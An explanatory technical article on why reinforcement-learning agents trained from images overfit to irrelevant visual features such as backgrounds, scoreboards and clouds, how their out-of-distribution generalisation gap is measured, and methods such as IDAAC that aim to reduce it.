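# Why visual reinforcement-learning agents overfit to appearance, and how their out-of-distribution generalisation is measured

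## Learning to act from images, and what an appearance shift changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in a game or simulated world and rewarding it when things go well. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent must choose its actions from images rather than from a list of where things are. Such agents can reach expert scores and still depend on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the sky. Researchers call this overfitting to appearance, and it shows when the images change but the task stays the same.

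In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a small platform game in which a skeleton runs to the right over uneven ground, jumping where necessary, in front of a plain black background. An episode lasts 500 time steps and counts as a success if the skeleton covers a distance of 490, nearly the most it could cover in that time. The agents succeeded in 95% of episodes against the black background, but when it was changed to purple and everything else stayed the same, their success rate fell to 1% and their average distance fell from 493 to 217.5. These figures are averages over ten training runs, each with its own seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). They use each run's best result from any point in training, so if anything they overstate how well the agents did against purple.

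### One step of learning from pixels

At every time step the game has a latent state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next: the skeleton's position and speed, and the profile of the ground ahead. The agent doesn't see these facts directly. It sees an image that a renderer makes from them, here a square of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. The encoder, the first part of the agent's neural network, reduces the image to 512 numbers. It has three convolutional layers, which pass small filters across the image and respond to local patterns, followed by one ordinary layer. The policy, the learned rule for acting, turns the 512 numbers into a probability for each of eight actions, which are the combinations of left, right and jump. The agent draws one of these actions, the simulator updates the latent state and gives a reward, and the cycle repeats.

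The reward takes no account of how anything looks. By default the game pays 0.2 points for each unit of new ground and charges 10 for a jump, 5 for standing still and 0.1 for each time step. The sum over an episode is the return, and the skeleton's average return was about −26 against black and −1,489 against purple. Some rough arithmetic suggests where the points went. A skeleton that covers 217 units in 500 steps makes no headway for around 280 of them, and at 5 points each that costs about 1,400. It seems mostly to have stood still. (The sum is only rough, because a run's best distance and its best return may come from different moments in training.)

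Nothing in this cycle labels pixels as ground or scenery. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the approach as end-to-end, meaning that the network maps raw pixels to joystick actions without hand-crafted features. Training adjusts the encoder and policy together, using only reward. If every training image has a black background, training never corrects how the network responds to a purple one.

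### How the reward changes the network

The most direct way to improve a policy is to try actions and make those that turned out well more probable. Policy-gradient methods do this by moving the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ given image $o_t$, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action did than the agent's usual play from that point. The skeleton agents learned by a popular version, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO uses each batch of experience for several updates, and since the batch came from a slightly older policy it needs a brake. It computes the ratio $w_t$ of an action's new probability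 to its old one and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective stops rewarding further increases in a good action's probability once the action is 20% more likely than before. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty when an update makes a good action less likely or a bad action more likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

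Q-learning takes a different route and learns what actions are worth. The quantity $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

in which $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network to make the two sides agree. Their agent stores its experience in a memory, draws past moments from it at random, computes the right-hand side with the previous round's weights, and shifts its own estimate towards the result. To act, it picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a fraction of random moves that let it explore.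 A single Atari screen does not show which way a ball is flying, so the network received the last four screens, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function that estimates the return still to come from the present image. The advantage is the return the agent got minus the critic's estimate. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) typically used a single convolutional network with separate outputs for the policy and the value, and shared all the other layers. PPO can also run in this form, with the critic's squared error added to the training loss. The skeleton agents were of this type, and their actor and critic both took the same 512 numbers as input. An error in predicting the return therefore changes the encoder, which changes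 the policy's input.

### The task in notation

A compact way to write all this down is as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step on incomplete information. Cherepanov and colleagues give each version of their game a visual setting $\xi$, which stands for such things as background, lighting and character design. The game under that setting is then the list

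$$\mathcal M_\xi=(\mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ \Omega,\ \rho_0,\ P,\ r,\ \gamma,\ O_\xi).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of latent states, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, and $\Omega$ is the set of possible images. The dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of initial states. The renderer $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ gives the probability of image $o$ in state $s$. An appearance shift is a change of $\xi$ between training and test. Only the renderer depends on $\xi$, so the shift leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar set-up to isolate observational overfitting, in which an agent overfits to image features that are irrelevant to the dynamics.

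The expected return of a policy $\pi$ under setting $\xi$ is

$$J(\pi;\mathcal M_\xi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with $T$ the length of the episode; setting $\gamma=1$ gives a plain sum, like the skeleton's scores above.

How can a change of renderer hurt, if neither the ground nor the reward has changed? Only by way of the action. For a policy that reacts to the current image and has no memory, Cherepanov and colleagues define the induced state policy

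$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\mathbb E_{o\sim O_\xi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\pi(a\mid o)\big],$$

which is the chance that the agent takes action $a$ in latent state $s$, averaged over the images the renderer might draw of that state. Suppose the skeleton stands before a step. Against black the network might jump with probability 0.9, and against purple, in the very same spot, with probability 0.1. The weights are identical, yet the game is now in the hands of a different player. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the equivalence is exact: running $\pi$ on the images produces the same distribution of states and actions, and so the same expected return, as running $\pi_\xi$ directly on the latent states.

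The generalisation gap measures the damage. Let $\mathcal D_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal D_{\text{eval}}$ be the distributions from which training and test settings come, and let $J(\pi;\mathcal D)$ be the expected return averaged over a distribution. Then

$$\Delta(\pi)=J(\pi;\mathcal D_{\text{train}})-J(\pi;\mathcal D_{\text{eval}}).$$

For the skeleton, one distribution contains only black and the other only purple, so the gap is −25.7 minus −1,489.4, or 1,463.7 points. A small gap does not always mean that a policy performs well. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. The gap therefore needs to be read alongside the scores themselves, and return is only one of the scores available.

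### New levels, new appearances, new tasks

The same subtraction can measure different things, depending on how the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Most of the tests described here are zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training under the new conditions.

One common test uses new levels from the training distribution. A level is one instance of a game, with its own layout, scenery or both. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of sixteen games in which a program generates unlimited levels. The paper recommends training on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy version, and testing on the full range. The same program generates the training and test levels, so there is no systematic difference between them. Even so, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and in some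 games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

A test with new appearances falls outside the training distribution. The purple background does, for example, because no training episode contained purple. Whether a test falls outside depends on how the agent was trained. If the researchers had drawn training backgrounds at random from a palette that included purple, the same test would have been inside the distribution.

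Other tests change the dynamics or the goal. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies agents that face unfamiliar physics, such as different gravity or friction, while the reward function stays fixed. An example of a changed goal is a new destination for a self-driving car. An agent may fail such a test even if it interprets the image correctly, because its old way of acting no longer works.

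Testing for overfitting to appearance means changing the appearance while keeping the dynamics and goals fixed. Researchers have often tested new levels and new appearances together, largely for convenience. In Procgen, a single seed determines the layout, artwork and object positions. A new level may therefore combine an unfamiliar layout with an unfamiliar backdrop, and a low score does not show which of them caused the problem. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation. Of these, 29 varied the image, but only 10 varied the image alone. Other tests mainly change the layout. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) divides the levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into training and test sets, but the test levels mostly reuse textures and objects from training in new layouts, so a poor score is weak evidence about appearance.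 The test is also not zero-shot, since the agent may continue learning for a million time steps on each test level.

### Why the early benchmarks could not show the problem

For years the field's standard benchmark was a collection of Atari games, and researchers usually trained an agent on a game and then reported its score on that same game. Nichol and colleagues wrote that reinforcement-learning research tended to "train on the test set". The 2013 agents of Mnih and colleagues, for example, beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three, playing the games they had trained on. When an agent is tested this way, $\mathcal D_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal D_{\text{eval}}$ in the notation above are the same distribution, so $\Delta(\pi)$ is zero for every policy. An agent that tracks the ball can get the same score as one that relies on an incidental feature of the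 screen.

Cobbe and colleagues showed how much a same-game score can hide when they imitated the Atari arrangement in Procgen. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most of the games the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers then drew the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The experiment shows that same-game scores can conceal memorisation of some kind, but it doesn't show that the agents had memorised scenery, because it changed whole levels and not appearance alone.

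More recently, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) returned to Atari in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They edited the memory of running games to produce variations that should be no harder for a person, and often easier. Some recolour objects, while others alter play, such as a version of the road-crossing game Freeway in which the cars stand still. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested did markedly worse on the variations overall, although one, IMPALA, still averaged above the human reference score. The 128 people in a companion study adapted far better. This is good evidence that high scores on the original games hid weaknesses in the agents. It does less to show what those weaknesses are, because the overall figure combines changes to the dynamics $P$, such as stationary cars, with changes to only the renderer $O_\xi$, such as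 recoloured objects.

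## How irrelevant scenery comes to predict reward

Recolouring a game can show that an agent depends on its colours, but not how it came to depend on them when the reward has nothing to do with colours or clouds. In 2019, Song and colleagues proposed an explanation that later researchers have both built on and disputed. They started from a case in *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

### The clock and the clouds

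In *Sonic*, the player runs through a long level, mostly to the right, while the view scrolls along. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for gains in horizontal position, until the agents reached a reward of 5,000. They then tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. To find out what the agents responded to, they drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, clouds, and background textures.

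Saliency maps can mislead, so Song and colleagues checked this one by training an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000. This is possible because the game is deterministic, so pressing the same buttons at the same moments always takes the character to the same place. Once an agent plays a level in much the same way every time, the scoreboard's clock shows how far it has got, and the agent can learn to jump over a pit at the twelfth second without seeing it.

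They also ran the opposite test, covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network designed for Atari games, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains of 8% and 11% look real, but they are small compared with the gap to 5,000. The scores aren't exactly comparable, because test episodes began from various points within the levels, but hiding the scoreboard evidently left most of the problem in place. Clouds and textures may explain some of the rest, and unfamiliar layouts probably explain much of it.

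The clouds predict reward because the view follows the character, so the background slides to the left as the character runs to the right. On any one level, each arrangement of clouds and hills therefore marks a place, and the place determines what comes next. An agent that jumps whenever a certain cloud reaches the edge of the screen does just as well there as one that jumps at the pit, but on the next level the same cloud may be over flat ground. A random video playing behind the game would be a different problem, because it is unrelated to progress and an agent would gain nothing by following it.

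### Splitting the image in two

To study the effect apart from everything else in a game, Song and colleagues wrote the image as

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the latent state and $\theta$ is the level number, which plays the same role as the visual setting $\xi$ in the skeleton game. The function $f$ renders what matters for the task, $g_\theta$ renders the scenery of level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two into one image. Only $g_\theta$ changes between levels; $f$, the dynamics and the rewards stay the same. The scenery $g_\theta(s)$ also depends on the state, as the clouds do, so within a single level it can predict the right action as well as $f(s)$ does.

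A policy that responds only to $f$ earns the same return on every level, so its generalisation gap is zero. Any true gap in this model must therefore come from a response to scenery, whereas a gap on new Procgen levels can have other causes. Song and colleagues relate this to a standard bound from learning theory, which limits the gap according to how flexible the available policies are. In this model, that flexibility reduces to how much the policies respond to $g_\theta$.

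Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reject the description of each level as a separate decision problem. They argue that there is only one problem, with one set of dynamics and a distribution over the images of each state. On their view, the agent overfits because it trains on too few images, much as a classifier does, and researchers shouldn't confuse this with the harder task of coping with many different environments. The gap is calculated the same way on either view, but theirs suggests that remedies for ordinary overfitting are the natural place to start.

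### A worked example with two weights

The mechanism already appears in a problem with two weights. Let the latent state be a single number $s$, say the distance of an object from its target, and let the right action be $-s$, which brings the object home. The cost is half the squared distance that remains, $\tfrac12(s+a)^2$. On the training level the image consists of two numbers, and both happen to equal $s$. One shows the object and the other is scenery. The policy is a weighted sum,

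$$a=w_f\,s+w_g\,s.$$

If $s$ has an average square of 1, the gradient of the cost is $1+w_f+w_g$ for either weight. Gradient descent from zero therefore moves both weights by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, both go to $-0.1$, then to $-0.18$, and eventually converge to $-0.5$. The agent then acts perfectly on its training level, where the object and the scenery each contribute half of the action $-s$. On a test level where the scenery has the opposite sign, the image is $(s,-s)$ and the action is $-0.5s+0.5s=0$, so the agent does nothing even though the object is visible.

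Adding a second training level with the reversed sign fixes this. The average gradient over the two levels is $1+w_f$ for the object's weight and $w_g$ for the scenery's. The object's weight therefore moves toward $-1$ regardless of the scenery's weight, which shrinks to zero.

The scenery weight decays much more slowly when the second level is rare. If that level supplies only 1% of the training data, the weights first move almost to $(-0.5,-0.5)$, as they would without it, and the scenery weight then decays fifty times more slowly than it would if the two levels supplied equal shares. An agent can therefore have seen the counterexamples and still retain most of its shortcut when training stops.

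Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that classifiers can rely on the background even when the object alone always determines the label and the background only tends to agree with it. Under a common type of loss, this reliance falls only as one over the logarithm of training time, so halving it would require squaring the time. To test this in neural networks, they made a balanced set of images, then copied those with the usual background until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks came to rely more on the background, although the copies added no new information. More training doesn't remove a second cause, which is that gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. Fitting many images by the object alone takes large weights, but a classifier can use smaller ones if it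 relies on the background for the majority and the object for the few exceptions.

Stronger scenery also supplies more of the action. If the training image is $(s,3s)$, gradient descent from zero ends at weights $(-0.1,-0.3)$, and the scenery supplies nine tenths of the action. Nine background pixels that each repeat $s$ would have the same effect. The order of learning matters as well. If the image is $(s,s)$ and the scenery weight has already reached $-1$, no error remains to move the object's weight from zero.

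Agents with full neural networks show a similar effect of order. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in mazes presented as images. Many of the agents were then trained to reach a different object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. When the two training goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they did when the goals had nothing in common. Their earlier learning had held back learning about the new feature. This is only indirect evidence about backgrounds, because the features belonged to the goal and not the scenery.

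*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports a small experiment with PPO, a standard algorithm, on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. One agent received the four numbers that describe the cart and pole, along with eight others that correlated with the best action during training. It learned to use the extra numbers and performed badly when they became noise. An agent that received only the four real numbers avoided this failure, but its designers had chosen those inputs for it, and the difficult part is finding out which inputs are relevant.

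### Many optimal policies on one level

Song and colleagues worked out the general case for the linear-quadratic regulator, a classic problem of control. The state is a list of numbers that follows $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$, each step costs $s_t^\top Qs_t+a_t^\top Ra_t$, and the best action is a linear function of the state, $a=P_\star s$. The cost has an exact gradient, so chance and poor exploration play no part in the result. The image is

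$$o=\begin{bmatrix}W_c\\W_\theta\end{bmatrix}s,$$

where the matrix $W_c$ is the same on all levels and $W_\theta$ is random for each. Both preserve everything in the state. By default the image had 100 relevant numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones.

The policy is a matrix $K$ with $a=Ko$. On a single level there are infinitely many optimal choices, among them

$$K_\alpha=\big[\,\alpha P_\star W_c^\top\quad(1-\alpha)P_\star W_\theta^\top\,\big]$$

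for every number $\alpha$, since each gives $\alpha P_\star s+(1-\alpha)P_\star s=P_\star s$. Only $\alpha=1$ ignores the scenery. Training doesn't lead there, for the same reason as in the small example. The cost depends on $K$ only through the action, so every update is built from images that the level can produce, and in those images the relevant part and the scenery always vary together. From zero weights, gradient descent that reaches an optimum arrives at $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

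With more levels the balance improves. For a problem that lasts a single step, Song and colleagues show that the solution with the smallest weights, which gradient descent reaches from zero, puts a share of $m/(m+1)$ on the relevant part after training on $m$ levels. The scenery of each training level makes up the remaining $1/(m+1)$ on that level. On a new level this contribution is mostly lost, and the expected cost, as a fraction of the cost of doing nothing, simplifies to

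$$\frac{1}{(m+1)^2}\Big(1+\frac{mn}{p}\Big),$$

with $n$ the number of state variables and $p$ the number of irrelevant ones. For $n=10$ and $p=1{,}000$ this is 25% after one level and 0.9% after ten. Real games need far more levels than that, but in this model the scenery of different training levels has nothing in common, and the policy is linear.

Random starting weights add a further error. Some combinations of pixels never occur in the training images, so the weights that respond to them keep their initial values and affect the action on a new level. If the weights start with a variance of 1, Song and colleagues' formula gives an error of 50 for $n=10$, $p=1{,}000$ and ten levels, compared with 5 for doing nothing. Starting weights in practice are usually much smaller. A variance of one over the number of inputs would reduce the error to about 0.05, roughly the size of the error from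 the learned shortcut. The skeleton agents' failure against purple may come from their starting weights rather than from a learned shortcut like the clouds, because colour could not predict anything when every training background was black.

In the full problem with many steps, Song and colleagues found that the gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so ten times as many dimensions would about triple it. The one-step formula shows no such growth because $W_\theta$ spreads the same signal over more numbers without making it stronger, unlike the nine extra pixels above. Song and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because the many-step cost has a more complicated shape, on which gradient descent tends to reach worse solutions. They have experiments to support this but no proof.

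Reasoning from regression to control can also go wrong in other ways. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied problems in which the agent trains from too few starting states to determine a single best policy. Gradient descent from zero picks the solution with the smallest weights in ordinary linear regression, but not in a control problem they built. The smallest-weight policy there takes no action in unfamiliar starting states, whereas the policy that gradient descent finds handles them better the longer the episodes are, and perfectly in the limit. The difference comes from exploration, because early, imperfect policies carry the system into states outside the training set, and the updates then correct the behaviour there too. The share of $m/(m+1)$ may therefore not hold in longer problems with several levels. Within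 a single level, however, exploration doesn't help with scenery that is tied to the state, because the two change together wherever the agent goes.

### Larger networks and memorisation

If many policies are optimal in training, which one the agent learns depends on its network and how that network is trained. Implicit regularisation occurs when the architecture or training method favours simpler solutions even though the loss does not penalise complicated ones. Song and colleagues looked for this effect by overparametrising networks, which means giving them more weights than they needed.

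Replacing the matrix $K$ in the linear-quadratic problem with a product of several matrices doesn't let the network represent anything new, because the product is still a single matrix. Yet adding layers or widening them shrank the generalisation gap, and the final policy had smaller weights overall. Existing bounds from supervised learning were almost useless for predicting this, because most of them grew with each added layer.

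The results were more mixed in simulated control tasks with ten training levels. More layers helped in CartPole when the network used tanh activations, and wider layers helped in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, when it used ReLU. Deep tanh networks could also train poorly, as they did on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Larger fully connected networks also scored better in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, but they had unlimited training levels, so that result is less relevant to overfitting to a few levels.

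For convolutional networks Song and colleagues turned the state into pictures, with one half of the image from $f$ and the other from $g_\theta$. IMPALA-LARGE, with 823,000 weights, generalised best, followed by IMPALA with 622,000 and NatureCNN with 600,000. CoinRun puts them in the same order. To see why, the researchers removed the relevant half and showed the networks scenery alone. A network can then do well only by recognising each training level and memorising how its scenery relates to the state, which is of no use on any other level. One might expect the largest network to be best at this. With a linear-quadratic problem underneath, it was the worst:

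| Network | Weights | Levels it could memorise |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30, but not 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2, but not 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | fewer than 2 |

Song and colleagues credit the extra residual blocks, groups of layers whose input also skips ahead and joins their output. A network that can't easily exploit scenery will rely on the relevant half of the image when it has both halves. The explanation is plausible, but the three networks differ in depth and design as well as size, so comparing them can't establish that size is what matters. Song and colleagues' own results with large image-recognition networks suggest that it isn't. After training on 100 CoinRun levels, residual networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored 10 on those levels and 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 in the test, so tripling the depth didn't raise the test score.

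In image classification, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on rare groups of images that go against the usual correlation, when training gave those groups extra weight. The two findings may be compatible, because a large network can memorise a handful of exceptions and use the shortcut for everything else, whereas the levels of Song and colleagues contain no exceptions to memorise. A bigger network therefore won't necessarily ignore scenery. The settings of the training method also matter, and Song and colleagues held these fixed. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger update steps make classifiers less dependent on spurious features. This may not carry over to agents, which generate their own training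 data.

### What the fixed construction leaves out

In the synthetic tasks, the function $h$ places relevant and irrelevant numbers side by side, always in the same positions, which makes the problem easier to solve than it is in a game. Song and colleagues point out that a penalty on the first-layer weights that receive the scenery removes most of the problem, and they set such penalties aside for this reason. In *Sonic*, a pixel that shows a cloud now may show an enemy a moment later, so no fixed set of weights receives only scenery. The study leaves open whether larger networks help agents that have a memory or use Q-learning.

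Some generalisation gaps have nothing to do with scenery. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that an agent trained on a few levels lacks information in any new one, even when everything is visible, because its experience doesn't determine which kind of level it is in. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on the gap from how far a visual change moves the encoder's output. This result gives a reason to want a stable encoder, but it doesn't explain why training produces an unstable one.

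The most important omission concerns the clock. In the model, scenery is a fixed function of the latent state, and the clouds roughly fit that description. The clock doesn't. A reading of twelve seconds gives no information about the character's position unless the agent plays the same way every time, so the correlation is the agent's own work. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent takes into account. The policy $\pi$ confounds it if, for example,

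$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a).$$

The left side is the reward for action $a$ in the situations that the policy reaches. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ means that someone places the agent in any situation that looks the same to it, including ones it would never reach by itself. An agent that looks only at the clock is always at the edge of the pit at twelve seconds in its own play, but an intervention could place it anywhere with the clock showing the same time.

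The main experiment by Suau and colleagues uses a small maze. A green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives a reward, and the agent can remember it. Once the agent has learned to take one route for green and another for purple, it can identify the right goal from its position alone and no longer needs the signal. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the right goal. Their score on the icy maze rose at first during training, then fell as they settled into fixed routes.

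Agents trained with a form of Q-learning did well on the ice if they kept their last 100,000 experiences, which included many older ways of playing. Agents that kept only the last 10,000 deteriorated too. For PPO, replacing 20% of the actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but wasn't enough in another task, where the agent has to fetch a key before it opens a door. Exploration therefore helps with this problem, but not when the scenery is tied to the state. All of these worlds are tiny grids without camera images, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much the effect matters in realistic settings. The scoreboard agent in *Sonic* is the best sign that it can matter when agents learn from screen images.

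A later paper looks at how the learning rule itself affects such habits. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, compares policy-gradient agents that weight their updates by the full return of an action with agents that use the advantage, which subtracts the value estimate. The advantage works out as

$$A=(1-P)\,\big(Q-\tilde Q\big).$$

Here $P$ is how often this combination of state and action occurs among all those that look the same to the agent, $Q$ is its return, and $\tilde Q$ is the average return of the others. If a combination makes up 95% of these cases, the difference between its return and that average is multiplied by 0.05, while a rare combination keeps nearly all of its difference. Habits therefore reinforce themselves less. In three small environments, agents trained on full returns failed when they left their usual path, while those trained on advantages coped. The subtraction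 doesn't always prevent this failure, since PPO normally uses advantages too and the PPO agents in the icy maze still failed. Suau finds that batch size and rescaling the advantages can change the outcome considerably. The subtraction also requires a value function, which can itself overfit to scenery.

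## Why estimating value draws scenery into the network

Predicting the return usually takes more information than choosing the next action, so the critic may rely on scenery that is of no use to the policy. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of Ninja, a platform game in Procgen. The opening views show the same situation against different background colours, and in both the agent should move right. A PPO agent finished the level with the black background in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and later rewards count for less, so the opening view of the black level has the higher value. But the goal is out of sight, so an accurate estimate has to use something that identifies the level, such as the background.

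The difference is small for an agent that always reaches the goal. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Raileanu and Fergus used, the values at the start of the two levels are 9.76 and 9.51. The difference grows if the agent often fails on one of the levels, because a failed episode gives no reward.

### Two levels with invented returns

Suppose moving right from the opening view leads to a return of 9 on the black level and 5 on the blue one, while moving left leads to 8 and 4. The agent sees both levels equally often and nearly always moves right. A critic that ignores the background does best by predicting about 7 on both levels, with a squared error of about 4. Let $b$ be $+1$ for black and $-1$ for blue. The estimate $7+2b$ has almost no error, so training the critic pushes the encoder to include $b$ in its output.

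The policy doesn't need $b$, because moving right is better by one point on either level. But if the policy shares the encoder, it still receives $b$. Suppose its preference for right over left is $u=2+0.5b$, which gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-u})$ for moving right. The weight of 0.5 might be left over from the network's starting values or learned in later parts of the levels, where recognising the level helps the agent choose. The agent then moves right 92% of the time on black and 82% on blue. On a new level whose background the encoder maps to $b=-5$, it moves right only 38% of the time.

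The value error explains why $b$ is in the encoder, but it doesn't determine how much weight the policy gives $b$. A policy that gave $b$ zero weight would generalise perfectly from the same encoder. Sharing the encoder makes $b$ available to the policy, but experiments are needed to show whether the policy uses it.

Hiding the background from the critic creates a different problem by making individual updates erratic. If the critic predicts 7 on both levels, moving right on the blue level has an advantage of $5-7=-2$, so the update makes this correct action less likely. Moving left on the black level has an advantage of $8-7=+1$, so the update makes this mistake more likely. These errors cancel on average. It would be best to give the critic information about which level it is evaluating, but withhold that information from the policy.

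### How IDAAC separates the two

Raileanu and Fergus's method, IDAAC (Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), gives the policy and the value function separate networks. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) had found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that separating the networks worked badly on its own, and that PPO needed shared features on Procgen. The policy's gradients are noisy and often carry little information, whereas the value error gives the encoder something to learn from at every step.

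IDAAC therefore trains the policy network to predict the advantage as well. In the example, moving left is one point worse than moving right on both levels, so predicting the advantage doesn't require the background. The policy network maximises

$$J_\pi+\alpha_s S-\alpha_a\,\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\hat A_t)^2\big]-\alpha_i L_E .$$

Here $J_\pi$ is the PPO objective and $S$ is a bonus for keeping the actions varied. The next term is the error in predicting the advantage $\hat A_t$, which comes from the separate value network. The coefficients $\alpha$ weight the terms.

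The last term, $L_E$, is adversarial. A small extra network, the discriminator, receives the encoded versions of two images from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first image came earlier. The encoder learns to defeat it by minimising

$$L_E=-\tfrac12\log D-\tfrac12\log(1-D),$$

which is lowest when $D=\tfrac12$ and the discriminator can only guess. The idea is that features which don't reveal the order of events can't reveal how many steps remain either. But because both images come from the same episode, a plain black background looks the same in each and says nothing about their order. The term works against scenery that changes along the way, like the clouds in *Sonic*, and much less against a fixed colour that identifies the level.

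### The Procgen results of 2021

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on unseen levels. The table gives average scores over all sixteen games, with PPO's score set to 100 in each column. DAAC is IDAAC without the adversarial term. Cobbe and colleagues' method, PPG, also uses separate networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict value.

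| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The adversarial term added only 1.4 points on unseen levels, well within the standard deviation of about 6 between runs. Raileanu and Fergus tested the other parts with two variants. One replaced the advantage prediction with a value prediction, and the other kept a single network and added an advantage prediction to it. DAAC beat both variants in most games, which suggests that using separate networks and predicting the advantage each helped.

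DAAC did not narrow the generalisation gap in every game. In BigFish, PPO scored 9.2 on training levels and 3.7 on unseen ones, while DAAC scored 20.1 and 17.8, so the gap fell from 5.5 to 2.3. In Ninja, the game that illustrates the argument, DAAC scored higher than PPO on both training levels (8.8 against 7.3) and unseen levels (6.8 against 5.9), but the gap grew from 1.4 to 2.0.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and did better on unseen levels, which they took as support for their explanation. But the number of levels could easily produce both effects, since 10,000 levels are harder to memorise than 200.

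In their most direct test of appearance, Raileanu and Fergus took 1,000 images from training levels and redrew each with ten other backgrounds. The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between the methods. They point out that several Procgen actions do the same thing, so the probabilities can change without affecting play. Even so, the test does not show that the agents with steadier features also behaved more steadily.

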